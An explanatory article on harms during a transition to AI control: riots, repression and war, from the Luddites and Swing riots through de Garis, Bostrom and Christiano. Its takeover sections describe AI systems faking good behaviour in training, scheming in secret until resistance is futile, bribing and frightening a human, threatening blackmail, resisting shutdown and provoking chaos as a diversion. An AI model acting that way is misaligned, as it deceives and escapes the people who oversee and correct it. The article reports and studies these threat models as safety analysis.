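# Risks of the transition to AI control: resistance, repression, war and economic collapse before a takeover is complete

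## What the transition period is and who might fight in it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical change in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain effective control over the world's important decisions without people knowingly granting it in a way they can reverse. It might take an afternoon or decades. If it takes more than a few days, people may notice while they can still respond, and they may disagree about how. Some could strike, riot or attack data centres, while others could welcome the change and defend it. Governments could crack down on either group, or go to war with a rival whose AI they fear. People could die in any of these fights, whether or not AI systems end up in charge.

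Experts disagree about whether a takeover could happen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence, some researchers think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. As of December 2026, no AI system controls a state. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading laboratories, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research.

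### The main terms

The definition of a takeover includes the words "knowingly and reversibly" because a government that lets software set its tax rates, and can switch the software off next year, has not lost control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a takeover in one of its short stories about how AI could lead to the death of almost everyone. In the story, a social media company's AI system bribes and frightens an employee of another AI company into copying the code of a more capable system. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

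The transition period begins with the first serious shift of power towards AI systems and ends when nobody can contest their control any longer. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, a global war breaks out after the announcement between people who accept the new rulers and people who reject them, and the period ends only when the second group loses.

Transition risk is the chance and size of harm during the transition period, whether or not AI control follows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a case that requires no takeover, in which automation causes mass unemployment, which leads to political instability and the breakdown of society. Deaths in that unrest would still count as transition harm.

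A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why the same kind of fault could matter in a very capable system. If the system's goals conflict with human interests, it may achieve those goals more fully in a world it controls, and it may fake good behaviour during training to gain power later.

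Researchers also use "misaligned" more loosely. An early chatbot told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as misalignment because nobody intended such output. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes a narrower sense, tied to fears of takeover, in which a model is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", which a rude or threatening chatbot does not necessarily do.

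"Loss of control" is a related term with an even less settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people instead of machines, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if the food supply is disrupted badly enough. One group may also have control in a situation where another has lost it. That is a good reason to expect conflict, because the group that can still achieve its goals may see no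 emergency.

### The same ending, reached in hours and in ten years

Imagine an ending in which AI systems run the power grids, the banks, the armed forces and most ministries, and nobody can dismiss them.

In the fast version, copies of one AI model already work in all of those places. At two in the morning they stop following instructions, lock out the administrators, freeze the accounts of anyone who might organise a response, and take over the drones that guard military bases. Ministers wake up to find that their orders reach nobody, and by noon the takeover is complete.

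Hardly anyone could resist a very fast seizure of control. A few technicians could cut the power to a data centre by hand, and some soldiers have equipment that works without a network, but they would have only hours to work out what was happening. The number of people hurt would depend almost entirely on what the systems did next, and could range from close to zero to everyone. If it were everyone, the seizure would be a single catastrophic event, meaning one sudden act or failure that does most of the damage at once. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing to a powerful AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". An article by the research group AI Impacts quotes that image and objects that an AI which killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too, because power stations and chip factories still need human workers. If the objection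 is right, even a very fast seizure would leave many people alive and needed for a while, and they might use that time to fight back.

Chin compares a sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent six months earlier, but he could do little once the army turned on him. The coup was quick, but the dictatorship that followed lasted seventeen years, during which the regime reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. The plotters were human and needed human soldiers, so the case is better evidence of how fast a government can fall than of what AI systems would do afterwards.

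In the slow version, companies replace most of their office staff with AI agents over three years, and unemployment climbs. In the fourth year the government lets AI systems draft its budget and fly its border drones. Laid-off workers blockade data centres, and the police use AI surveillance to clear them out. In year six the main issue in an election is a promise to switch the systems off, and the losing side rejects the result. In year seven a neighbouring country, afraid that it will soon be too weak to defend itself, bombs a chip factory. The government declares emergency rule and never lifts it. By year ten ministers sign whatever the systems propose, because nobody left in government knows how to run the grid or the army without them.

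Nearly everybody, including workers, voters, judges, soldiers and foreign governments, could resist at some point in those ten years. Far more people could also be hurt along the way, including families without an income, protesters in prison, police officers, and civilians near the chip factory. Other people do most of this harm. No AI system in the story has to disobey anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that doesn't require AI disobedience either.

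Sources disagree about whether the slow version would be so violent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, although periods of disruptive technology have repeatedly produced organised revolt. On Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would suppress a revolution. Jedlička's evidence is historical analogy, which he treats as a guide to thinking and not as a forecast. He also grants that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order, so resistance could bring the catastrophe closer.

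The two versions are the ends of a range, and a real case could mix them. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell, wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value, and rebounded, all within half an hour. The failure took minutes, but it followed years in which traders handed their work to fast algorithms.

### Four conflicts

**Citizens against their government or AI companies.** People who have lost their work or privacy may turn on the firms that build AI and the state that protects those firms. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers displaced by earlier automation. A government may respond with repression, using force, surveillance, arrest or censorship to stop opposition.

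A company may also fight on its own behalf. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, in which no machine rebels, robotics firms become self-sufficient and their employees grow more loyal to the firm than to the country. One firm destroys foreign spy drones and launches an unauthorised counterattack. Its own government sends in the police, the firm responds with a cyberattack, the army moves in, and similar civil wars start elsewhere. Finally, a cornered company releases a pathogen for which only its staff have a vaccine, and most of humanity dies.

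**People who want AI rule against people who do not.** Jedlička expects two blocs. His "AI-loyalists" are people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, such as its employees and suppliers, along with people who have grown attached to AI companions. Their opponents, the "anti-AI radicals", know the technology mainly through lost jobs or lost independence. In Critch and Tsimerman's takeover story, more than a few percent of humanity but less than half side with two misaligned AI systems and win with their help. But people could fight just as bitterly over a proposal to hand the government to a perfectly well-behaved AI, because they would still disagree about who should rule.

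Chin treats **war between states** as an indirect effect of the race to build AI. The race raises tension, and then almost any incident can start a war. Critch and Tsimerman describe one way such a conflict could escalate. Automation makes countries less dependent on trade with each other, so each has less to lose from a war. Their armies hand border defence to fleets of drones with fixed "red lines", and politicians tighten those lines to look tough in negotiations. One small violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses a deeper line on the other side, and the exchange keeps escalating even though the drones are working as programmed. The leaders would like to stop but fear looking weak.

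**Humans against AI systems** is the conflict most people picture, and the only one of the four that usually requires misaligned AI. It may be hard to recognise. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario of *Infinite Potential*, a set of exercises by the American policy research institute RAND, participants played the US National Security Council's principals and responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against another country, turning a conflict with AI into a war between states.

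So the first three conflicts could break out even if engineers completely solved misalignment. The harm also doesn't depend on a takeover succeeding. Stix and colleagues use the term "bounded" loss of control for events that cause great damage but that people manage to contain, though possibly with heavy losses. Cutting off a rogue system that also runs hospitals and payments would cause such losses.

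Upheaval may occur even without an attempted takeover. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, before it exists. He compares this to a bank run: if enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could set off riots or a coup even if the belief were false.

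### Many deaths, extinction and loss of control

Discussions of AI risk often treat different outcomes, such as mass death and extinction, as if they were the same. Chin puts the threshold for a catastrophe at around several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a disaster that killed billions would still not be extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would happen to the survivors.

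The third outcome is permanent loss of control without mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could stay numerous and prosperous yet permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation is going. Humans are poorer in Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, where AI systems come to own most of the economy but still follow a legal system they share with humans. The blog compares humanity's position there to that of Native Americans in the modern United States.

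Extinction and permanent loss of control both fall under "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Mass death on its own does not, and some simple arithmetic shows why this matters for transition risk. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential catastrophe into two parts:

P(existential) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a disaster)

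Here a "disaster" is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and Q is the chance that humanity, after such a disaster, still avoids every permanent outcome. The last term covers peaceful loss of control. In an invented example where the chance of a disaster is 20 percent and Q is 90 percent, the first part comes to 2 percent. The other 18 percent consists of disasters from which humanity recovers. These could include a war that killed a billion people, which an estimate of transition risk has to count even though an estimate of existential risk would not. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave such cases a separate entry in a 2023 list of possible outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. The entry covers most humans dying for reasons other than takeover, such as war during a period of rapid change.

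The outcomes can also come years apart. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. In his scenario, humans would lose control through economic competition and psychological manipulation, without a battle. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that loss of control need not be catastrophic. For example, computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

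## 1811 to 2008: Machine-breaking, and the first forecasts of a war over intelligent machines

Workers in England had been breaking machines since the second half of the seventeenth century, according to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, but the best-known attacks began in 1811. The workers wanted to keep their jobs and wages, and nobody then feared that machines would take over the country. Their attacks are some of the best evidence of how people and governments behave when machines replace human work. The idea of a war over machines cleverer than people came later, first as satire in the 1860s and then, from 1989, as a serious forecast by an AI researcher.

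### The Luddites

On 11 March 1811 armed workers attacked a stocking factory in Arnold, near Nottingham, and destroyed its knitting frames. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the frames were a new type that made wide fabric for cheap seamed stockings, and the workers claimed to take orders from a "General Ludd". Most knitters worked at home on a frame they rented from a master. This made the attacks easy, according to the history site The Victorian Web, because the frames were scattered around the villages and a band could smash one and disappear. By February 1812 the Luddites had smashed about a thousand machines, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000.

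In 1812 the attacks spread to the woollen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester. The Yorkshire Luddites were mainly croppers, skilled workers who finished woollen cloth. According to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, they objected that shearing frames and gig mills were replacing their labour.

The government sent about 12,000 troops according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, or about 13,000 according to EBSCO. Since 1788 the penalty for breaking a stocking frame had been seven to fourteen years in a penal colony. Parliament raised it to death in *The Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812. The Act covered anyone who destroyed a frame used for stockings or lace, cut the work on it, or wrecked mill machinery that prepared wool or cotton for those trades. It also covered anyone who broke into a building intending to destroy frames or the work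 on them, even if they destroyed nothing. People who had someone else's frame in their house had to report an attack on it to the owner within 24 hours and to a magistrate within 48, or face a fine and prison.

Between 60 and 70 Luddites were hanged, 17 of them at York in January 1813. According to Macmillan's account, they were hanged for machine-breaking. But according to Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812*, judges preferred older laws and seem to have passed no death sentences under the 1812 Act. Three of the men hanged at York had murdered William Horsfall, which was already a capital crime. The Act expired in March 1814, and its replacement set a maximum penalty of transportation to a penal colony for life.

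The main wave of attacks was over by December 1812. EBSCO attributes this to both vigorous suppression and an improving economy, so the Luddite case is weak evidence that force alone ends a revolt.

### The Swing riots

Eighteen years later, farm labourers rose against the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand with a flail was dull, heavy work, but it could supply up to half a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

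The riots began in Kent in August 1830. Caprettini and Voth (*Rage Against the Machines*, 2020) count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials, and call the riots the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing* cites a damage estimate of £120,000.

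The rioters were farm workers and village craftsmen. The historian John Merriman, in *Captain Swing*, puts their average age at 27 to 29 and the size of their bands at 25 to 1,000 people. They sent farmers letters signed "Swing", the name of a fictitious leader, telling them to destroy their machines or the rioters would do it. They mostly targeted prosperous farmers, since only those could afford the machines, and Merriman suspects that smaller farmers were not sorry to see their rivals suffer.

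Army units eventually put the riots down. The courts heard 1,976 cases and passed 252 death sentences, but only 19 people were executed, all but three of them for arson. Judges sent 644 people to jail and sentenced 505 to transportation, of whom 481 sailed. The Whig government that took office in November 1830 was harsher than its predecessor. The University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* argues that the government could rely on wider public support because it was also pressing for political reform, which mattered more to people outside the farming districts.

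In *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, Griffin (2009) used archives from four south-eastern counties and found that protest changed form after these sentences. Historians had long believed that the sentences crushed the movement. Open machine-breaking almost stopped, but arson in 1831 was far above the level of any year before the riots, and nearly eleven times what the standard history had recorded. One farmer near Fareham lost property to arsonists in February 1831 although he had long since stopped using his threshing machine. Some towns still had garrisons, which may explain why people turned to secret attacks. Griffin agrees that the movement eventually faded, with only scattered protests remaining by the autumn of 1833.

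The riots delayed the spread of threshing machines. Many farmers put theirs aside after 1830 to placate the labourers, or because their landlords told them to, according to Collins's history of *Threshing Machines*. The machines returned when fewer people depended on the flail. They spread faster after 1835, when farms needed more labour for other work, and especially after 1850, when workers were leaving the countryside. Even in the 1860s, some employers were careful not to displace too many people at once.

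A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported a much larger effect, in which technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. The published article omits this from its abstract and conclusions, so the finding deserves less weight than Collins's account.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

The timing alone does not prove that threshing machines caused the unrest. Harvests had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached England. Landowners had also enclosed common land where labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth tried to separate the effect of the machines from other possible causes.

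To locate the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. They then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in those with at least one.

This comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on riots. Farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine, or some unknown feature of a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots. The researchers therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other influence on riots, and they chose soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and British farmers found wheat harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines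 for a reason unrelated to how discontented their labourers were.

The calculation has two parts. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a parish with nothing but heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots, after adjusting for population and other differences. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then dividing one number by the other gives the effect of a machine:

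0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 extra riots per machine

The main risk is that heavy soil affected riots in some other way, but Caprettini and Voth found no sign of this. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest as other parishes, and the two groups were similar in population density, occupations and spending on the poor.

The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but the figure of 6.4 is less reliable. The newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a newspaper advertisement for one. If the records caught about one machine in nine, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 10. Taken at face value, it would account for about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31.

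The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half, probably because displaced labourers could move to town for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive because they relied on simple correlations, as the soil method was too weak to use on half the data.

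### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Swing riots show that machines can cause violence by taking away people's income, even when the machines make the country richer. They also suggest that violence is more likely when machines displace many workers at once and leave them few other jobs. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, the machines created no new skilled jobs for them, and many had no other work to go to. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with more recent cases, such as the replacement of telephone operators, which were gradual and affected a small part of the workforce. An AI system that could do most office work would be more like the threshing machine, particularly if it could also do the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. In a blog post for LSE, the two economists recommend social safety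 nets and alternative employment over slowing down the technology.

These riots are poor evidence of how often machines provoke revolts. Historians study them because they were exceptional, and Caprettini and Voth themselves call unrest caused by technological unemployment rare. Jedlička uses a wider set of historical cases to argue that AI will provoke an uprising. Such an argument, whether it draws on those cases or on the 1830 riots, also has to count the many labour-saving machines that spread without an uprising.

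The comparison is weakest as a guide to who would win. A few labourers with hammers could destroy a threshing machine, but destroying one data centre does little if copies of the same AI system run in ten others. The government of 1830 also needed human soldiers, magistrates and witnesses, any of whom might have sympathised with the rioters. A government with capable AI might need far fewer people, a possibility that researchers began to model in 2025 and 2026. Because the frames and threshing machines could not pursue goals of their own, machine-breaking provides evidence about conflict between citizens and their government, but almost none about conflict between humans and AI systems.

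### Samuel Butler's war against the machines

The English writer Samuel Butler imagined machines that might one day rule. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published his theory of evolution. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than plants or animals. He wrote that people were breeding their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

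The takeover he described is peaceful. People become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably live better than before. The machines have a reason to treat people well, because they need people to feed and repair them and to build new ones. AI Impacts made a similar point about AI and power stations a century and a half later. But Butler expected people to depend on the machines too, with more people every day spending their lives looking after them.

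He then called for "war to the death" against every machine. If people replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that would prove their servitude had already begun. The letter is at least partly a joke (he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but serious writers still make one of its arguments, that the longer people wait, the more they depend on the machines and the harder it becomes to get rid of them.

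Butler described such a war in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country where, some five hundred years earlier, a learned book had persuaded people that machines would one day become conscious and overtake them. The country split into "machinists" and "anti-machinists". The narrator hears that the long civil war that followed halved the population. The anti-machinists fought with the best weapons they could get and invented several new ones. They won, wiped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines and burned every treatise on mechanics.

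The figure of one-half is hearsay within a satire, and the narrator does not explain how many people died in the fighting and how many starved or fled. The story is relevant to transition risk because half the population is lost in a war over a danger that has not arrived. The fictional book says that no existing machine is to be feared, only what machines may become, and that it is safer to stop them early. People cause all of the harm, and no takeover ever happens.

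### Hugo de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who designed artificial brains, turned a similar story into a forecast. In an essay he wrote in 1989, he argued that global politics in the twenty-first century would center on whether the dominant species should be humans or "artilects" (artificial intellects), his name for machines far more intelligent than people. He predicted a bitter conflict, possibly a military one, but did not estimate how many people would die. He also considered two ways to avoid it. A world government could enforce a ban, or the people who wanted artilects could be moved to a distant planet.

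By 2008 he no longer offered a way out. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence, argued as follows:

1. Technology will make artilects possible this century. He estimated that the human brain processes about 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second and that a handheld device could eventually process 10<sup>40</sup>, which is a trillion trillion times as many.
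2. Some people, the "Cosmists", will want to build them. For many it will be a kind of religion, and companies and armies will have their own reasons to support it.
3. Others, the "Terrans", will see artilects as a threat to the species, because nobody could be sure that such machines would not decide to exterminate humans as pests.
4. The Terrans will conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking billions of lives. They will have to strike before the artilects exist, since afterwards it will be too late.
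5. The Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves.
6. Weapons will be so much deadlier by then that the war will kill billions of people.

He expected the conflict to build up slowly. As household robots became noticeably smarter every year, people would take sides and form political parties. Then opponents would assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. (Threats and attacks over AI did occur in 2026, but they were nothing like a war.) Finally, the Terrans would seize a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists would hit back.

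De Garis's claim about hardware is the least important, because the war he describes would start before any artilect existed, and requires only that many people believe artilects are coming. He expected memory chips to store one bit per atom by about 2020, which did not happen, and he admitted that raw speed is not intelligence.

De Garis's evidence for the two camps is weaker than he suggests. At the end of his talks he asked for a show of hands on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and the audience usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. These audiences had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they risked nothing by voting yes. De Garis also noticed that most of them, like himself, were torn. People who are torn rarely kill each other over the question, and an evenly split vote could just as easily come from undecided people as from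 two opposing camps. He counted a third group, the "Cyborgs", who would want to become artilects by adding parts to their brains, but he expected the Terrans to treat them as Cosmists.

The argument for killing in advance deserves more attention, because it does not depend on hatred. It is an argument for a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects the other side to be stronger later. Suppose the Terrans care only about keeping the expected number of deaths low. Then killing K people makes sense to them if

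(reduction in the chance of extinction) × (world population) > K

An attack that killed 5 million Cosmists would be expected to save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction for the world's 8 billion people by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who took the danger seriously could easily believe the attack would do that.

But de Garis also says the Cosmists will be ready, so the Terrans would be choosing a war that kills billions. By the same formula, a war that killed 2 billion people would have to lower the chance of extinction by 25 percentage points to be justified. The war might not lower that chance at all, since the Cosmists could win, or armies on both sides could rush to build smarter weapons. A Terran who believed all of de Garis's forecast would have a strong reason not to strike.

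The formula also leaves out less drastic steps a government could take, such as closing laboratories, restricting chips or arresting people who broke a ban. De Garis argues that economic and military pressure would make a ban impossible. In a 2001 draft of his book *The Artilect War*, he pointed to rivalry between the United States and China, neither of which could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. This is a good reason to doubt that two rival states would agree on a ban. But by 2008 his scenario included a world government for the Terrans to seize, and a government strong enough to carry out a global purge should also be strong enough to enforce a ban.

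In a mailing-list message of 22 June 2000, prompted by a television documentary about the artilect war, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) wrote scornfully that de Garis and the computer scientist Bill Joy seemed to enjoy "getting in front of television cameras and acting concerned". He saw no sign that either man was trying to prevent the disasters he predicted, and thought they had chosen their forecasts and remedies for dramatic effect. Most of his criticism concerns their motives, and he does not identify which part of the argument fails. But his complaint about prevention has some force. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, said that he wanted to raise the alarm while there was still time, but also that work on artificial brains should continue for another thirty years or so because they would be so useful. He even wrote that never building artilects would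 be a greater tragedy than human extinction.

### Where the billions of deaths come from

In the 2001 essay, de Garis started from an estimate that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, including wars, purges and genocides. He extended the trend to the late twenty-first century, with its deadlier weapons, and arrived at billions of deaths, or "gigadeath".

However, a total for one century doesn't establish a trend, and this one mixes different kinds of killing. Purges and genocides depend on what a government decides to do and how many people obey, and some of the worst needed only simple weapons. The total was also uncertain. By 2008 de Garis had changed it to about 300 million without explaining why.

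The 2008 paper does contain a trend, in a graph of deaths from three past wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second World War. De Garis gives no equation, but one is easy to fit. If the toll grew at a steady rate from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, it doubled about every 21 years. At that rate, a war in 2080 would kill 6.6 billion people, so his "billions" does follow from the graph.

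But the same curve gives about 400 million deaths for a major war in 1995, and no such war took place. By 2100 it gives nearly 13 billion, more people than are alive today. The rise would also look far less regular if the graph included the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864. By common estimates, that war killed around 20 million people, about as many as the First World War, with much simpler weapons. Part of the rise reflects population growth, since the world had more than twice as many people in 1945 as in 1815.

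Deadlier weapons raise the number of people a war could kill, but they may also make leaders more reluctant to start one. The largest wars since nuclear weapons were first built in 1945 have killed far fewer people than the Second World War. De Garis's graph does not include this drop, which could be due to deterrence or to luck, and eighty years is too short a time to tell which.

The graph also gives no probability that the war will happen. De Garis wrote in 2001 that he saw "no way out", but his conclusion depends on four uncertain steps. People must form two hostile camps, one camp must decide to kill the other, no government must be able to stop them, and the war must spread across the world. If each step had a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of the war would be 6.25 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how far a chain of plausible steps can fall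 short of certainty. The forecast is still hard to dismiss entirely, because a 6.25 percent chance of a war that kills 3 billion people amounts to an expected toll of about 190 million deaths.

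## 2008 to 2022: Sudden takeover, slow takeover, and how much time each leaves for conflict

In a 2008 paper, de Garis expected people to fight over superhuman machines for years before anyone built one. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a takeover so quick that hardly anyone would have time to fight. Over the next decade, the best-known writing on AI takeover mostly shared Yudkowsky's assumption, so it contained little about riots, repression or war. From 2019, other researchers described slower takeovers, in which people might recognize the danger in advance and fight over what to do.

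### One system with a decisive lead

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each split atom causes k more to split on average. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction keeps growing. An AI that improves its own design could behave in the same way, with each improvement making others possible. At k = 0.9994, one initial improvement leads to a limited total:

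1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,700 improvements

At k = 1.0006, the process does not stop on its own. A system could therefore seem unremarkable for years, pass k = 1 without anyone noticing, and then improve rapidly.

The analogy doesn't show how fast this would happen. A round of splitting in a reactor takes a tiny fraction of a second. At k = 1.0006, the pace of improvement doubles about every 1,155 rounds, so if each round needed a month of experiments, one doubling would take 96 years. A sudden takeover needs a k well above 1, very short rounds, or both. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this online in late 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations spread across many firms, so that no single system would get far ahead of the rest.

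The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of sudden takeover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that nobody could stop its holder from taking over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one chapter, summarises his scenario in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own progress. Next, it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan and pretending to be nice. It acts openly only in the last phase, when resistance is useless.

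An AI that will be much stronger next year has reason to stay secret, because it would be a mistake to attack now or give anyone a reason to switch it off. In *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists the idea that governments would have time to respond as one of several "false assumptions". MIRI expects that anything such a system did visibly would probably be meant to cause chaos or distract important people. So even a sudden takeover could involve some human conflict, if the AI provoked it as a diversion.

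Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still argued that the end would be sudden in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* summarises it, one AI breaks free and humanity's fate is sealed before people realise what is happening. According to a review in Lawfare, the book left three questions open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen during the transition period, before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

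### Losing control while the figures improve

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought failure would probably look different. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that adopts AI widely, over years, without solving the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In the first of the essay's two parts, the danger comes from measurement.

In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is very good at tasks whose results are easy to measure. As companies and governments rely on it more, they get better at raising profits, lowering the number of reported crimes and improving survey results, but not necessarily at serving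 customers or preventing crime.

At first the measures and the real goals improve together, but eventually the measures can improve without the real goals improving. A police force, for example, can reduce complaints by catching burglars, or by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. People notice such abuses and add new rules or better measures. But as the systems grow more complicated, AI takes over writing the rules too, and it again works towards something measurable. In the end, human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that constantly improves through trial and error.

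In Christiano's scenario, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and educated observers can reasonably disagree about whether AI systems serve worse purposes than shareholders or corrupt officials do. Christiano expects some popular movements for reform but thinks they will mostly aim at the wrong targets. A country that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily, but he doesn't discuss whether it would fight while it still could. Kulveit and colleagues later developed a similar idea, which they called gradual disempowerment.

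### How a war could trigger the failure of many systems

The second part of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which developers create by accident. Developers train a model by trying huge numbers of variations and keeping those that score well. Some variations may do the task because they "want" to do it, and others because good scores get them deployed and trusted. Both kinds score well, so selecting for high scores can keep either. Christiano didn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but he found it plausible that they would appear by default.

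For years these systems behave well, since being useful is the best way to gain influence. They run companies, advise ministries and help operate armies. A few fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing property and resist when officials try to shut it down. People fix these problems as they arise, but catching every small failure early may hide the larger danger, because they may never see a medium-sized failure that frightens them into doing more.

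Meanwhile, society loses the ability to manage without automation, until it could not recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time. Other systems and people can cover for a single broken system, but not if the power grid, the banks and the police all fail together. Once people cannot recover from such a failure, an influence-seeking system may have more to gain from the chaos afterwards than from continued good behaviour.

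Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. One reason is that the ability to recover is lowest in a crisis, so a crisis will probably be the first time that recovery is impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's engineers and spare equipment can replace 30 percent of its automated systems in peacetime, but only 15 percent when half of the engineers are in the army and enemy missiles have hit the warehouses. The country could recover from a failure of 20 percent of the systems in peacetime, but not during the war.

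The crisis also causes failures, because AI systems are least reliable in situations unlike those they trained on, and a war produces many such situations at once. When a few systems malfunction, the disruption gets worse and puts more systems in unfamiliar conditions, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. For example, logistics software that wasn't trained on port closures might send fuel to the wrong places, and hospitals that run short of power might then overload the systems that allocate patients.

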